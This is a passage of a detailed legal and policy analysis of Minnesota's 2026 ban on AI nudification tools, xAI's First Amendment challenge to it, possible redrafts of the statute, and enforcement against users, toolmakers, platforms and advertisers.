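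Kosseff also thinks xAI has strong arguments, but he told MPR News that Minnesota probably has a better case than California had for its election deepfake law. A court blocked much of that law on First Amendment grounds. It restricted political speech, which courts protect most strongly, while fabricated intimate images are much easier to regulate.

None of these three scholars defends the ban as written. The nearest thing to a defence comes from Indicator's Alexios, who worries that striking down laws against overwhelmingly abusive tools to protect unlikely uses would throw "the baby out with the bathwater". This point also matters legally, because a court will void a law for overbreadth only if the lawful uses are substantial. It is persuasive for dedicated nudification sites but much less so for general image editors.

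All of these people commented in late July, within days of xAI's complaint and before the state filed its full defence on August 14. In its brief, the state does not answer their main criticisms of the drafting, but it does raise the burden of proof in a facial challenge, an obstacle that has little to do with drafting.

### What xAI has to prove

Under *Moody v. NetChoice*, xAI has to show how the ban works across everything it covers, not just in its most troubling uses. The lower courts in *Moody* had mainly considered feeds like Facebook's. The Supreme Court sent the cases back because those courts should also have considered other services the laws might cover, such as direct messages and online payments.

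In *GLBT Youth in Iowa Schools Task Force v. Reynolds* (2024), a case about an Iowa law on school library books and teaching, the Eighth Circuit threw out an injunction because the trial judge had not made the comparison that *Moody* requires. The Minnesota Attorney General cites two later Eighth Circuit decisions, both from 2026, in which challengers failed to meet their burden.

xAI has not given the court much to compare. Its complaint says that Grok makes "many" protected images, and offers examples such as colouring pages, restored family photographs and advertisements for candles. The ban doesn't cover those pictures, so they count for neither side. Its better examples are a few pictures of politicians. The state borrows a phrase from *Green*, the decision on copy-protection technology, and says that these do not add up to the "lopsided ratio" that a challenger must show.

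A challenger can win with data on how much lawful speech the ban covers. In *Stevens*, the Supreme Court found that the market for hunting pictures and videos was vastly larger than the market for the cruel videos that Congress wanted to ban. xAI could make a similar comparison by taking a random sample of Grok's edits of real people and counting how many the ban covers and how many of those are lawful. Only xAI can do this, and if it withholds the records, a judge may suspect that the results would be embarrassing.

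### Why the missing count hurts both sides

The state does not have a count either. Its most striking figures, the 70,000 reports and 50,000 suspended accounts, come from xAI and are not based on the statute's definition. Some of the reports may concern pictures that users uploaded or requests that Grok refused. If strict scrutiny applies, the state has to justify its ban with evidence, and it can't show how much of what it has banned is abuse.

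The broad definition of an intimate part makes this gap more important. The following breakdown of 100 pictures that the ban covers is invented, but it shows how the result could depend on one disputed group.

| Kind of picture | Number | May the state ban it? |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic nude made without consent | 40 | Probably, under a well-drafted law |
| Swimwear or shirtless picture made without consent | 50 | Disputed |
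| Picture of the user's own body, satire, news or medicine | 10 | Probably not |

If the state may ban the swimwear pictures, the law's valid applications outnumber the invalid ones 90 to 10, and the facial challenge fails. If the state may not ban them, the invalid applications outnumber the valid ones 60 to 40, and xAI has at least a serious argument. The legislature created this risk by adding swimwear pictures to a ban on nudity. If it had banned only nudity, the law would have covered 40 abusive pictures and at most 10 lawful ones in the same sample.

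The ban covers every nudification tool, so a court would have to consider pictures from the dedicated sites as well as Grok's. Nearly everything those sites make is probably abusive, which favours the state. But nobody knows how many pictures they produce, so a court could not say how much they strengthen the state's case.

xAI might avoid the counting altogether. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), charities challenged a California rule that made them all report their major donors to the state. The Supreme Court struck down the whole rule without comparing good and bad applications, because its lack of tailoring was the same in every case. xAI could argue that strict liability is a defect of this kind, since the ban lacks a mental-state requirement whether the picture is a malicious fake or a piece of satire. Minnesota would answer that the owner of an undressing site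 knows exactly what the site is for, so the missing requirement does that owner no injustice. The answer is fair as far as it goes, but *Smith* and *Webster* both treated the lack of a knowledge requirement as a reason to invalidate the law, without asking how many sellers had known what they were selling.

If the facial challenge fails, xAI can still argue that the ban is invalid as applied to Grok. The state responds that it may punish Grok for making child sexual abuse material, obscenity or revenge porn, but that doesn't justify punishing Grok for a picture of a shirtless senator. A court could bar Minnesota from enforcing the ban against such pictures and leave the rest of the law in force, which would protect satirists without shielding the undressing sites.

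## Testing laws and redrafts on sample images

Minnesota's 2026 ban covers all the wrongful pictures among the seven below, but also three lawful ones. The table applies three other laws to the same pictures: Minnesota's earlier crime of sharing deepfakes (section 617.262), the TAKE IT DOWN Act's crime of publishing digital forgeries, and the federal child pornography provision on identifiable minors. None of the three covers a lawful picture, but all may fail to cover a nude of a 15-year-old.

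1. A boy runs a 15-year-old classmate's photograph through a dedicated nudification site. The result shows her standing naked, and he shows it to nobody.
2. A man uses the same site on a photograph of his former partner, an adult, and posts the result to humiliate her.
3. A woman uses a general image editor to make a nude from her own photograph and keeps it private.
4. An AI-made picture shows President Trump, the vice president, several cabinet members and an unknown woman wearing bathing suits in the Lincoln Memorial Reflecting Pool. Trump posted it himself, according to Griffith (2026), in *Elon Musk's AI company sues Minnesota Attorney General Ellison over nudification ban*.
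5. An AI-made picture shows Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois and Chris Christie, a former governor of New Jersey, as sumo wrestlers.
6. A user generates a nude of an adult who does not exist.
7. A man gets past the strong safeguards of a general image editor, makes a nude of an adult colleague and posts it.

The fourth and fifth pictures come from xAI's complaint. In the table, "covered" means that somebody is liable. The ban makes the toolmaker liable, the next two laws make the person who shares the picture liable, and the last applies to anyone who shares, receives or keeps it. "Wrongful" means a nude of a real child, or of a real adult who did not consent.

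| Picture | Minnesota's 2026 ban | Section 617.262 | TAKE IT DOWN Act, crime | Identifiable-minor law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classmate, never shared | Covered | Wrongful but not covered | Wrongful but not covered | Wrongful but probably not covered |
| Former partner, posted | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered (adult) |
| User's own picture | Lawful but covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
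| Reflecting pool | Lawful but probably covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Sumo wrestlers | Lawful but probably covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Synthetic adult | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Colleague, strong safeguards | Covered, despite the company's precautions | Covered | Covered | Not covered (adult) |

### The contested verdicts

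The identifiable-minor law covers the classmate's picture only if it shows a lascivious exhibition of her genitals, and a plain standing nude probably does not. In that case none of the four laws applies to the boy, since the ban penalises only the site.

Section 617.262 seems not to apply to the classmate's picture because the boy showed it to nobody. But the Minnesota Attorney General argues in the xAI case that a tool disseminates a nudified picture by delivering it to the user, and giving a picture to one person counts as dissemination under the section. If that argument is right, the site's owner may already be guilty under this older law, provided the owner should have known that the girl did not consent. According to FindLaw's copy, the statute protects online services from liability for content "provided by another person", but a picture generated by the site's own software may not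 count as such content.

The state may not want to win the point that section 617.262 already reaches toolmakers. If it wins, xAI can describe that section as a less restrictive alternative to the ban, because the section requires intentional sharing and at least negligence about consent.

The former partner's picture is an easy case unless the man writes "AI-generated" across it before posting. The TAKE IT DOWN Act might not apply to the labeled picture, because a viewer could tell it from an authentic one. The ban would still apply, because the site delivered the picture without a label.

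The reflecting-pool picture is harder. In the complaint Griffith quotes, xAI counts the chests of the president, the vice president, the interior secretary and the woman as intimate parts, and says the secretary of state's arguably counts too. The woman probably does not belong on the list, because the ban protects only identifiable individuals, and she is not one if the software invented her. But one recognisable man is enough for the ban to cover the picture.

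The Minnesota Attorney General writes that xAI is wrong about how the law applies to its pictures of politicians. The state's parody argument is more convincing for the picture of the sumo wrestlers than for the one of the reflecting pool, which a hurried viewer might mistake for a real photograph. But the realism condition applies to the body part, not the scene, so the law probably covers both pictures.

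A toolmaker has another possible defence if there is a shirtless photograph of one of these politicians. Minnesota's ban applies only if the new picture shows a body part that "an original unaltered image" did not. When a user types a prompt without uploading a photograph, the text does not specify which image is the original. The company would argue that it is the shirtless photograph, and the state would argue that it is an official portrait.

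The other two Minnesota and federal laws on adults cover neither picture of politicians, because their lists of body parts do not include a man's bare chest.

The image of the synthetic adult could be contested if it happened to resemble a real person. Under the ban, a person is identifiable if anyone can recognise them from the image. But a woman who looked like the person in a generated nude would still have to show that the software had worked from a picture of her, or at least that some photograph of her counts as the original.

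For the colleague's picture, the company's best argument is that it did not "allow" what it tried to block.

### Narrower anatomy

Each redraft below makes one change to the ban as enacted. The first restores the list of body parts from the legislature's first draft: the genitals, the pubic area, the anus and a woman's exposed nipple. The two pictures of politicians would become legal, and the legal status of the other sample images would not change.

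Excluding the disputed swimwear pictures would make the law much easier to defend under the First Amendment, because xAI would have to find unconstitutional applications among realistic nudes of real people, where lawful uses are much rarer.

The loss is also large, because a tool could legally put a woman into a bikini or transparent-looking underwear without her consent, which is close to what many Grok users wanted in January 2026. Some toolmakers would probably design products to stay just within the law. The legislature could cover sexualised underwear pictures in a separate section, so that a court could strike down that section alone, but it would have to define "sexualised" clearly enough to survive a vagueness challenge.

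A drafter might want to keep buttocks on the list, as the European Union did. A sumo wrestler's belt leaves them bare, so the picture of Christie and Pritzker could be illegal again, depending on the camera angle. An exception for satire would then be more important.

### A consent defence for adults

The second change gives toolmakers a defence if they can show that everyone depicted agreed to the specific image and was an adult, including when the original photograph was taken. The user's picture of herself becomes legal if the company matched her face to the photograph and recorded her agreement. The classmate's picture stays illegal even if the classmate requested it.

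This defence does not cover the reflecting-pool picture. Trump posted it, so he presumably did not mind how he looked, but he could not consent for the vice president or the cabinet.

With this defence in the law, xAI could no longer complain that the state punishes it for letting users nudify themselves. The ban would also look more like the five laws on real intimate images that state courts have upheld. It would still differ from them, because those laws made the absence of consent part of the offence, so the prosecution had to prove it.

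The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 5271* (2026), a bill against users, shows the alternative. It would make it a crime to nudify an image of another person. According to track.mn, a bill-tracking site, the prosecutor would have to prove that the user acted intentionally and knew or had reason to know that the person shown did not consent. This rule is reasonable for a user, who usually knows whose photograph he uploaded. It would be a poor rule for toolmakers, because the attorney general would have to identify and question up to 10,000 people to penalise a site for 10,000 pictures.

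Consent makes enforcement harder even when the law treats it as a defence. Investigators would have to examine records that a dishonest company could forge, and some of the recorded agreements would come from people pressured by their partners. But this difficulty is small compared with the benefit of the change, because very few of the known victims agreed to anything.

### Knowledge or recklessness

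A mental-state requirement would address the objection most likely to succeed in the Eighth Circuit, but it is hard to decide what the company should have to know.

If a toolmaker must know about the particular picture, almost no toolmaker will ever be liable, because software makes the pictures and no employee looks at them. Even the undressing site could say that it had never seen the classmate's photograph. If a toolmaker only has to know that its tool sometimes nudifies people, every large company will be liable, because they all know that filters fail. The knowledge requirement would then not change the result for the colleague's picture.

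A better rule would hold the company liable only if it knows, or consciously ignores a substantial risk, that users have a working way to nudify people with its tool, and then fails to act. Nudification is the undressing site's product, so its operator knows this from the first day, and the classmate's and the former partner's pictures stay illegal. The company in the colleague's case did not know about the weakness the man used, so it would not be liable unless it later learned of the weakness and left it open.

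If a mental-state requirement were the only change, the user's own picture and the two pictures of politicians would still be illegal, because a company that deliberately permits them acts knowingly. The requirement reduces the pressure on companies to block too much, but it does not legalise anything that the definition covers.

The first victims of each new weakness could no longer recover anything from a company that had no warning. The attorney general would also need internal documents to prove what employees knew. In xAI's case, some of the evidence is already public because its complaint includes the number of abuse reports it has made. But if such reports become the main proof of knowledge, companies have a reason to look less hard for abuse. The statute should therefore state that a report alone does not prove a violation if the company also fixed the problem.

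### A safe harbour for reasonable safeguards

A safe harbour protects a company that meets a stated standard, even if some nudified pictures get through. It changes the same verdict as the mental-state requirement, because the company in the colleague's case had strong safeguards and the undressing site had none. Unlike under the mental-state requirement, the company would have to prove that its safeguards were good enough, which is fair because it has the test results.

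The word "reasonable" is not enough on its own, because any company would say that it has strong protections. MPR News reported that xAI already says Grok has "rigorous protections".

Suppose a hypothetical image editor makes 10 million edits a day, and 1 in 100,000 is a nudified picture that the safeguards should have stopped. That is 100 such pictures a day, or 36,500 a year. The company could truthfully advertise that 99.999 percent of its edits are free of nudification, while the attorney general could point out that it produces a new nudified picture about every 14 minutes. If each picture counts as a separate violation, the maximum penalty under the ban as enacted would be $50 million a day.

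Neither figure shows whether the safeguards are any good, because that depends on how many people tried. The same 100 pictures could come from an excellent filter or a terrible one:

| Assumed nudification attempts a day | Pictures that get through | Share of attempts that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 200 | 100 | 50% |

A statute or regulation should therefore measure successful nudifications as a share of attempts rather than of all edits. Otherwise, a company could improve its score by attracting more people who want to restore old photographs. Outside testers should do the measuring, because a company that fails to recognise a disguised request will leave it out of its own count of attempts. The law should also set a deadline for fixing weaknesses, so that a company with a low failure rate must still fix a weakness that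 users have been sharing for months.

A single maximum rate would still let large companies produce many more nudified pictures than small ones. At the illustrative rate of 1 in 100,000, a small editor making 10,000 edits a day would produce one nudified picture every ten days. The large editor would produce 1,000 times as many with equally good software. A legislature could require stronger safeguards from larger services, since they can afford them and their failures hurt more people.

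Testers can use photographs of consenting adults, but a tester who requests and receives a sexual image of a real child may have committed a crime. The safe harbour would therefore need a lawful testing procedure, possibly one that stops the request before the software produces a picture.

The constitutional gain is that a careful company would no longer have to choose between ruinous penalties and withdrawing its product. The state would lose its cases against companies that met the standard, and people like the colleague would have to sue the user instead. If the standard were weak, the state would lose many more cases, because even a mediocre filter would make a company immune.

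### An exception for matters of public concern

The last change would make both pictures of politicians legal without changing the other verdicts. Minnesota could hardly object, since the state already says its ban exempts satire. Putting the exception in the statute would protect companies from private lawsuits and from a later attorney general who read the ban differently.

The exception also covers serious uses that require realism, such as the documentary maker's picture of a humiliated prisoner, though none of the seven cases tests such a use. If the legislature first narrowed the anatomy the law covers, adding the exception would not change any verdict in the table, but it would still be needed to protect the prisoner's picture.

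The main problem is that the exception for matters of public concern comes from laws on sharing images. A court decides whether speech concerns a public matter partly from its context, which a newspaper supplies when it publishes a picture. A toolmaker has only a photograph and a prompt, so it cannot tell whether a nude image of a governor will illustrate a story about a smear campaign or be sent to the governor's children.

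Abusers would exploit this uncertainty. Women in politics are obvious targets, and a man who made a fake sex scene depicting a senator could call it commentary. The legislature could limit this abuse by denying the exception to images of sexual acts or exposed genitals unless the company knew of a specific news, documentary or similar purpose. That change would restrict some lawful satire, so a court might reject it, but both of xAI's sample pictures would remain legal.

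### Pictures that would still escape

With all five changes, the ban would cover only the classmate's and the former partner's pictures, so it would not prohibit making any of the lawful ones. The colleague could no longer sue the toolmaker, though the man who posted her picture would still be guilty under section 617.262 and probably under the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

If he had kept the picture to himself, nobody would be liable under any of the four laws. Nobody would be liable in the boy's case either if he had got past a good filter instead of using an undressing site. Only a law on users can reach them, and SF 5271 would be such a law. The Minnesota Legislature posted the bill on May 8, 2026, the day after the governor signed the ban. track.mn gives the maximum sentence as two years in prison, a $4,000 fine or both.

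SF 5271 copies the ban's definition of nudifying, and another Minnesota bill, on creating or sharing nudified images without consent, takes its list of body parts from the same sexual assault law as the ban, according to the Minnesota Legislature. Under that list, the person who made the reflecting-pool picture might face a criminal charge unless the law exempted satire. The narrower list of body parts therefore matters even more in a law on users, who could go to prison for a picture of a shirtless politician.

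SF 5271 would also need a different rule for the classmate. As track.mn describes the bill, the prosecutor would have to show that the boy knew or had reason to know that she did not consent. The legislature should drop that element for images of minors, and give juvenile courts an offence less serious than a felony for a first picture that nobody else has seen.

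## Enforcing the law against users, platforms and toolmakers

Prosecutors have won long prison sentences against people who fabricated sexual images of real women and children, mostly under laws older than the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Action against companies has achieved much less, consisting of a round of federal warning letters, two settlements with people behind undressing sites, and several undecided lawsuits against xAI. Nobody has shown that any of this reduced the use of nudification tools.

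### The first prosecutions of users

James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, became the first person convicted under the TAKE IT DOWN Act when he pleaded guilty in April 2026. According to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes*, he harassed at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025 with nude images, some real and some AI-generated. He sent fabricated pornographic videos of one woman to her co-workers. He also threatened to circulate explicit images of victims unless their mothers sent him nude photographs. He admitted cyberstalking, producing obscene images of child sexual abuse and publishing digital forgeries.

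A judge sentenced him to 15 years on September 8, according to *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026). The new crime can explain little of that sentence, because it carries at most two years for a forgery of an adult and Congress created it only in May 2025, near the end of the harassment. But it gave prosecutors a charge that fit the fake images of adults. Ohio law offered no such charge, because the state has no statute specifically on deepfakes.

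Strahler was easy to find. Beck's *Fake Images and Real Victims* reports that he posed as a sympathetic friend to one victim while sending her anonymous messages. Local police questioned him two days after she went to them, and they say he confessed. He started again after his release, and the FBI arrested him after more women came forward. The case is therefore a poor guide to how police would fare against a stranger, and Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) reports experts' warnings that such prosecutions are getting harder.

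Federal prosecutors in New York announced two more cases under the Act in May 2026. One defendant, a 51-year-old from New Jersey, allegedly posted fakes of politicians, actresses and musicians on a page with at least 2.1 million visits. The FBI identified him by matching his profile picture to driver's licence records. The other, a 20-year-old from Texas, allegedly published about 113 albums showing at least 50 women, including images made from yearbook graduation photographs. Neither man had been tried when Beck wrote in July.

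All three cases involve persistent harassment or a huge audience. Beck doubts that the Act will do as much about isolated abuse, such as one man who makes a few pictures of one colleague. Federal prosecutors have limited time, so local police will mostly handle those cases, and they need a state law to enforce.

Where the victims are children, prosecutors already have strong laws:

- In Georgia, a man who had stocked drink machines in schools received 40 years after a conviction on 118 counts of sexual exploitation of children. Croft (2026), in *Man sentenced after using AI to make sexual images of minors*, reports that officials counted more than 150 victims.
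- In Ohio, a man received 14 years for distributing real abuse images and using AI to morph pictures of children he had access to, according to the Justice Department's *Hilliard man sentenced to 14 years in prison for using AI*.
- In Utah, a man received five years for possessing digitally altered abuse images on his phone, according to the Justice Department's *Washington County Man Sentenced to Five Years’ Imprisonment* (2026).

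Existing statutes already allow courts to imprison adults like these. Those statutes have gaps for images of adults and for nude images of children that are not sexually explicit. The Ohio sentence also covers real abuse images, so it doesn't show what a court would impose for morphing alone.

### xAI's suit against a user

On July 14, 2026, xAI sued Terry Harwood, a 67-year-old from South Carolina, in federal court in Texas. *X.AI v. Harwood* is apparently the first case an AI company has brought against a user over output from the company's own system, according to The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. Maruf reports in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials* that South Carolina authorities had already arrested Harwood and three other men on charges of sexually exploiting minors. The criminal charges and xAI's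 claims are still allegations.

xAI says that Harwood broke its terms of service by uploading ordinary photographs of adults and minors and asking Grok to sexualise them. It calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control" and accuses him of writing misleading prompts to defeat its safeguards, according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok*. The uploads ran from December 8, 2025, to February 18, 2026, according to Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. By xAI's own account, then, he was still trying a month after the company announced its January restrictions.

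If xAI wins, any damages will compensate the company for its legal risk and reputational harm. The people in the photographs would have to sue separately. Masnick (2026) stresses in *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* that xAI is itself being sued over the same kind of image. The suit may deter some users, but it also lets xAI tell a court who it thinks is responsible in a case where no victim is the opposing party.

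Minnesota's lawyers cite xAI's 2026 enforcement figures in round numbers. PetaPixel's *xAI Sues Man for Using Grok to Create CSAM Deepfakes* (2026) gives the exact figures: 52,222 suspended accounts and 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. xAI also counts 244 arrests, about one for every 300 reports. That ratio can mislead because one person can generate many reports, some users live abroad, and an arrest can come months after a report. Masnick confirms that some arrests of Grok users followed the company's reports, so the reporting has had some effect.

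The figures do not show how many attempts Grok blocked, how many pictures it made or how many arrests led to convictions. Lieff Cabraser, a law firm suing xAI for a group of minors, alleges that the national center found 90 percent of the company's reports unusable by early 2026 because they lacked information identifying the user. If that is true, better reports might lead to more arrests than any new offence would. A legislature could require toolmakers to include the account details they hold when they report a suspected crime against a child.

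### What the FTC has done about platforms

The TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty took effect on May 19, 2026, and the FTC opened a website that day for complaints about platforms that ignore removal requests. It had written to 15 large companies the week before, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of the duty. On May 20 the FTC sent warning letters to 12 nudification sites, which it said appeared to be violating the Act because they gave victims no way to request removal. A violation can cost up to $53,088.

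These letters are weaker than they sound. In its template, the FTC (2026) asks each site to contact it within 48 hours about its plan to comply, and identifies the violation as the lack of a removal process. An owner could apparently fix that by adding a request form, then continue generating fake nude images of real people. The form would help few victims, because most of the images never appear on the site.

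Some such sites may also not be covered platforms. A site that doesn't host users' posts is covered only if its regular business is to "publish, curate, host, or make available" nonconsensual intimate images. The FTC can argue that a site makes an image available by delivering it to the customer. An owner would answer that Congress meant sites where other people can see the images.

The FTC can also use its general power over unfair business practices, which does not depend on the Act. It used that power in 2018 against a company that had disclosed people's intimate images without consent. A similar case against an undressing site could target the service itself.

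In September the FTC was still inviting victims to report platforms that had not acted within 48 hours (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). No FTC lawsuit under the Act appears to have been reported by then. Four months may have been too short to build a case, or large platforms may be complying. A count of complaints and removals would show which explanation is right.

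### San Francisco's suit against undressing sites

San Francisco brought the most productive case against toolmakers. In August 2024 David Chiu, the elected city attorney, sued the owners of some of the most-visited undressing sites, which Fortune (2024) describes as based in Estonia, Serbia, the United Kingdom and elsewhere. California law lets a city attorney sue over unlawful business practices, so Chiu did not need to find a victim and show which site had made her picture, which is often impossible to prove. His deputy told the Los Angeles Times (*AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit*, 2024) that the images carry no marks linking them to a website.

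In the first settlement, in 2025, Briver LLC, which had allegedly run two of the sites, agreed to pay $100,000 and accept a permanent injunction, according to the Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025). The injunction bars Briver from operating any nudification site. A second defendant, Richard Tang, first claimed that free speech and Section 230 protected him, according to Particle.news' *San Francisco Wins Settlement in AI Deepfake Porn Lawsuit*. He later settled too, so his defences produced no ruling that other courts could follow.

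Chiu told Indicator that the city had served eight defendants, expected default judgments against at least three others and was still trying to serve one (*San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*). A default judgment establishes liability when a defendant never responds, but to collect, the city would still have to find money or property that a court can reach. Eleven of the original sites had shut down, "at least in California", but a site that blocks Californians can still serve everyone else.

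### The suits against xAI

State attorneys general have also pressured xAI. In January 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into Grok's images and sent the company a cease-and-desist letter, and 35 attorneys general wrote jointly to demand better safeguards. The company can contest or ignore a cease-and-desist letter until somebody sues.

Victims have gone further. The Minnesota Attorney General listed these lawsuits in the August 14 brief defending the state's ban, and mentioned no ruling in any of them:

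| Who is suing xAI | Where and when | What they allege | Status in mid-August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors, for a proposed class of victims | Federal court in California, March 16 | Grok turned their photographs into child sexual abuse material | Complaint amended July 7, now with five plaintiffs |
| Two Arkansas families, separately | Federal court in Arkansas, July 23 and July 29 | Users made such images of their daughters, who are under 15 | Just filed |
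| A Labour member of the British Parliament | United Kingdom, reported June 3 | Users made fake images of her being drugged for a sexual assault | Filed |

The California plaintiffs blame the product's design. Lieff Cabraser (2026) says that xAI promoted a "Spicy Mode", left out prevention measures that its competitors used and instructed Grok to assume good intent when a user wrote "teenage" or "girl". According to Ars Technica's *Lawsuit* (2026), the plaintiffs allege in their amended complaint that one man made 7,000 explicit images from a single photograph of his stepdaughter, taken when she was 11, and that Grok flagged nothing. If they prove this, xAI will struggle to argue that only skilled deception gets past its safeguards.

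One of their claims relies on Masha's Law, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Doe v XAI Grok CSAM Class Action 2026* (2026). The two girls in *Boland* each received $150,000 under the same federal statute. The plaintiffs must show a violation of one of the criminal laws listed in Masha's Law, and the child pornography laws generally require the offender to act knowingly. The court may therefore have to decide whether xAI had to know about a particular picture or only about what its product was doing.

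The First Amendment and Section 230 will not obstruct the British case, because neither applies in an English court. That case appears to be the High Court claim that The Next Web describes as a test of whether a developer is liable for what its users make. A ruling for the MP would not bind American judges, but it could give xAI a financial reason to change Grok everywhere.

### Why Section 230 may not protect a toolmaker

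Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, is usually the first defence an internet company tries. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". A content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so the section does not protect a company for content it helps to create.

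If a man uploads a finished fake nude to a social network, the victim generally can't sue the network under state law, because the network only hosts the image. Suppose instead that he uploads a photograph of a clothed person and an AI model returns a nude version. He supplied the photograph and the request, but the model generated the nude body, which is the part that makes the image unlawful, so the toolmaker seems at least partly responsible for it.

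The leading case on partial responsibility is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. A roommate-matching site required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and matched them by their answers. The court held that the site had helped to develop the allegedly discriminatory content by requiring those answers. The site remained protected for whatever users wrote in an open comments box. The court contrasted the required questions with "neutral tools" that people misuse on their own initiative.

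xAI's description of Grok as a neutral tool closely follows that language. Its argument would be that a prompt box resembles the comments box, since the user alone decides to ask for a nude. The weakness is that the comments box displayed only what people typed into it. Grok returns a detailed picture of a body that no user entered. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court argument in 2023 that Section 230 might not protect AI-generated content for this kind of reason, but a remark at argument decides nothing.

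Plaintiffs can also avoid the dispute over authorship by suing over the product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents whose sons died in a car crash sued over a Snapchat feature that displayed the user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving. The Ninth Circuit let the case proceed because the parents' claim treated Snap as the maker of a dangerous product, not as a publisher of anyone's posts. The minors suing xAI in the same circuit make a similar complaint about design. xAI would reply that its design is harmful only because of the pictures it produces, whereas speeding is dangerous even if nobody posts a picture.

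Section 230 does not block federal criminal prosecutions. Courts have generally limited this exception to prosecutions, so it may not cover a private suit under Masha's Law, even though the plaintiff must prove a federal crime. If it doesn't, the minors suing xAI would have to show that the company helped create the images or that their claims do not treat it as a publisher. Their case could produce one of the first important rulings on the question.

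Drafters can improve a state law's chances in court by basing liability on making the image or failing to install safeguards, rather than on hosting what users post.

### People and software that the law cannot easily reach

Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based AI models on his phone. Even a perfect safeguard at one company would have left him many alternatives. Beck infers from these numbers that he was looking for models built for sexual content, whose makers are the least likely to obey a safeguards law.

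Operating from abroad partly protects some of those makers. In June 2026 American authorities seized two websites that published fabricated nudes of famous women, as TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports. Italian authorities had alerted them to the sites, and French police arrested a man in Nice who allegedly helped run them. The case took cooperation among three countries and involved victims who included politicians and several countries' first ladies, so a schoolgirl whose classmate used an obscure foreign site cannot expect the same effort.

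Closing a site does not stop its owner from registering another domain name. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* says the city added new sites and owners to its complaint and wants the owners blocked from opening similar sites. The additions do not prove that the old sites came back, since the city may have found businesses that already existed. An order against a named owner is still more useful than one against a web address, if someone can identify the owner.

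Nobody can shut down a model that people have already downloaded. It runs on the user's own computer, so no company can refuse a request, keep a record or report a crime. Enforcement therefore depends on what the user does with the images. Investigators found the Wisconsin engineer Steven Anderegg through images he had allegedly sent on Instagram. If he had sent nothing, they might never have found him. Authorities can still enforce the law against websites that distribute models adapted for undressing people, which would at least make the models harder for beginners to find.

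### Advertising, app stores and payments

Owners of undressing sites and apps can hide abroad more easily than their businesses can do without customers, many of whom they find through advertising on large American platforms. In July 2026, the Tech Transparency Project traced at least 7,600 such advertisements to GatherOne, a Beijing-based agency. *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI ‘Nudify’ Ads from China, NGO Says* (Purnell, 2026) describes GatherOne as one of Meta's few advertising partners in China. The Tech Transparency Project linked 210 Facebook pages to the agency, and 43 of them ran these advertisements, which broke Meta's rules (The Next Web, 2026).

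Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026) argues that Meta appears to tolerate the agency's violations because the Chinese market is lucrative. The numbers alone cannot establish a motive, but repeat offenders suggest that Meta is at least ignoring information it has. Indicator's 2026 audit, *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, found at least 5,909 advertisements for sites or publishers that Indicator had previously reported to Meta. Dropping the agency, GatherOne, would remove thousands of advertisements but still leave a large problem, because only about 40 in Indicator's sample appeared to come from it, judging by similar names.

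Meta's legal exposure is uncertain. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* points out that Meta approves advertisements and earns money from them, unlike ordinary posts. But courts have often applied Section 230 to advertisements that someone else wrote. Section 230's exception for federal crimes matters more here because the group found apparent child sexual abuse material in some of the advertisements.

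Enforcement can also target app stores. On July 16, 2026, Chiu sent cease-and-desist letters to Apple and Google about 13 apps, eight in Apple's store and five in Google's, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026). No court had issued an order, despite the headline of Tate (2026), *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*. But under AB 621, California's law on suppliers, such a letter can start the 30-day period if it contains sufficient evidence.

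Suppliers also know who their customers are. Chiu told ABC7 News (*SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites*) that his office had tracked site owners partly by contacting the companies that provided their search and payment services. A state could make this routine by letting investigators demand customer records quickly, with a judge's approval. Unlike a ban on tools, this power would barely affect lawful image editing.

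### Whether enforcement has reduced use

No study has measured how many people stopped using nudification tools because of a prosecution, a lawsuit or a new law. San Francisco has counted the sites that closed, but their customers may have moved to other sites. In Spain, a juvenile court put 15 students on probation for spreading AI-made nudes of their classmates, but Fortune found that the tool they used was still easy to reach.

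Advertising offers the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. By June 2025 Indicator had identified more than 10,000 advertisements for these tools on Meta's platforms. Meta then announced stricter enforcement and new detection technology. Indicator's *Meta ran 4,000 more ads for AI nudifiers* reports the ads that its journalists and the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, found after that announcement, and the 2026 audit found at least 11,000 more. Meta's measures did not stop the advertising, but the counts can't be used to tell whether it rose or fell, because they cover periods of different lengths and may reflect different amounts of searching.

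San Francisco's case could allow a better test. If some sites blocked only Californians, researchers could compare visits to all known undressing sites from California with visits from other states, before and after the blocks. A fall in California alone would suggest that enforcement reduced use. If Californians' visits to the remaining sites rose by as much as their visits to the blocked sites fell, the lawsuit only shifted use from some sites to others.
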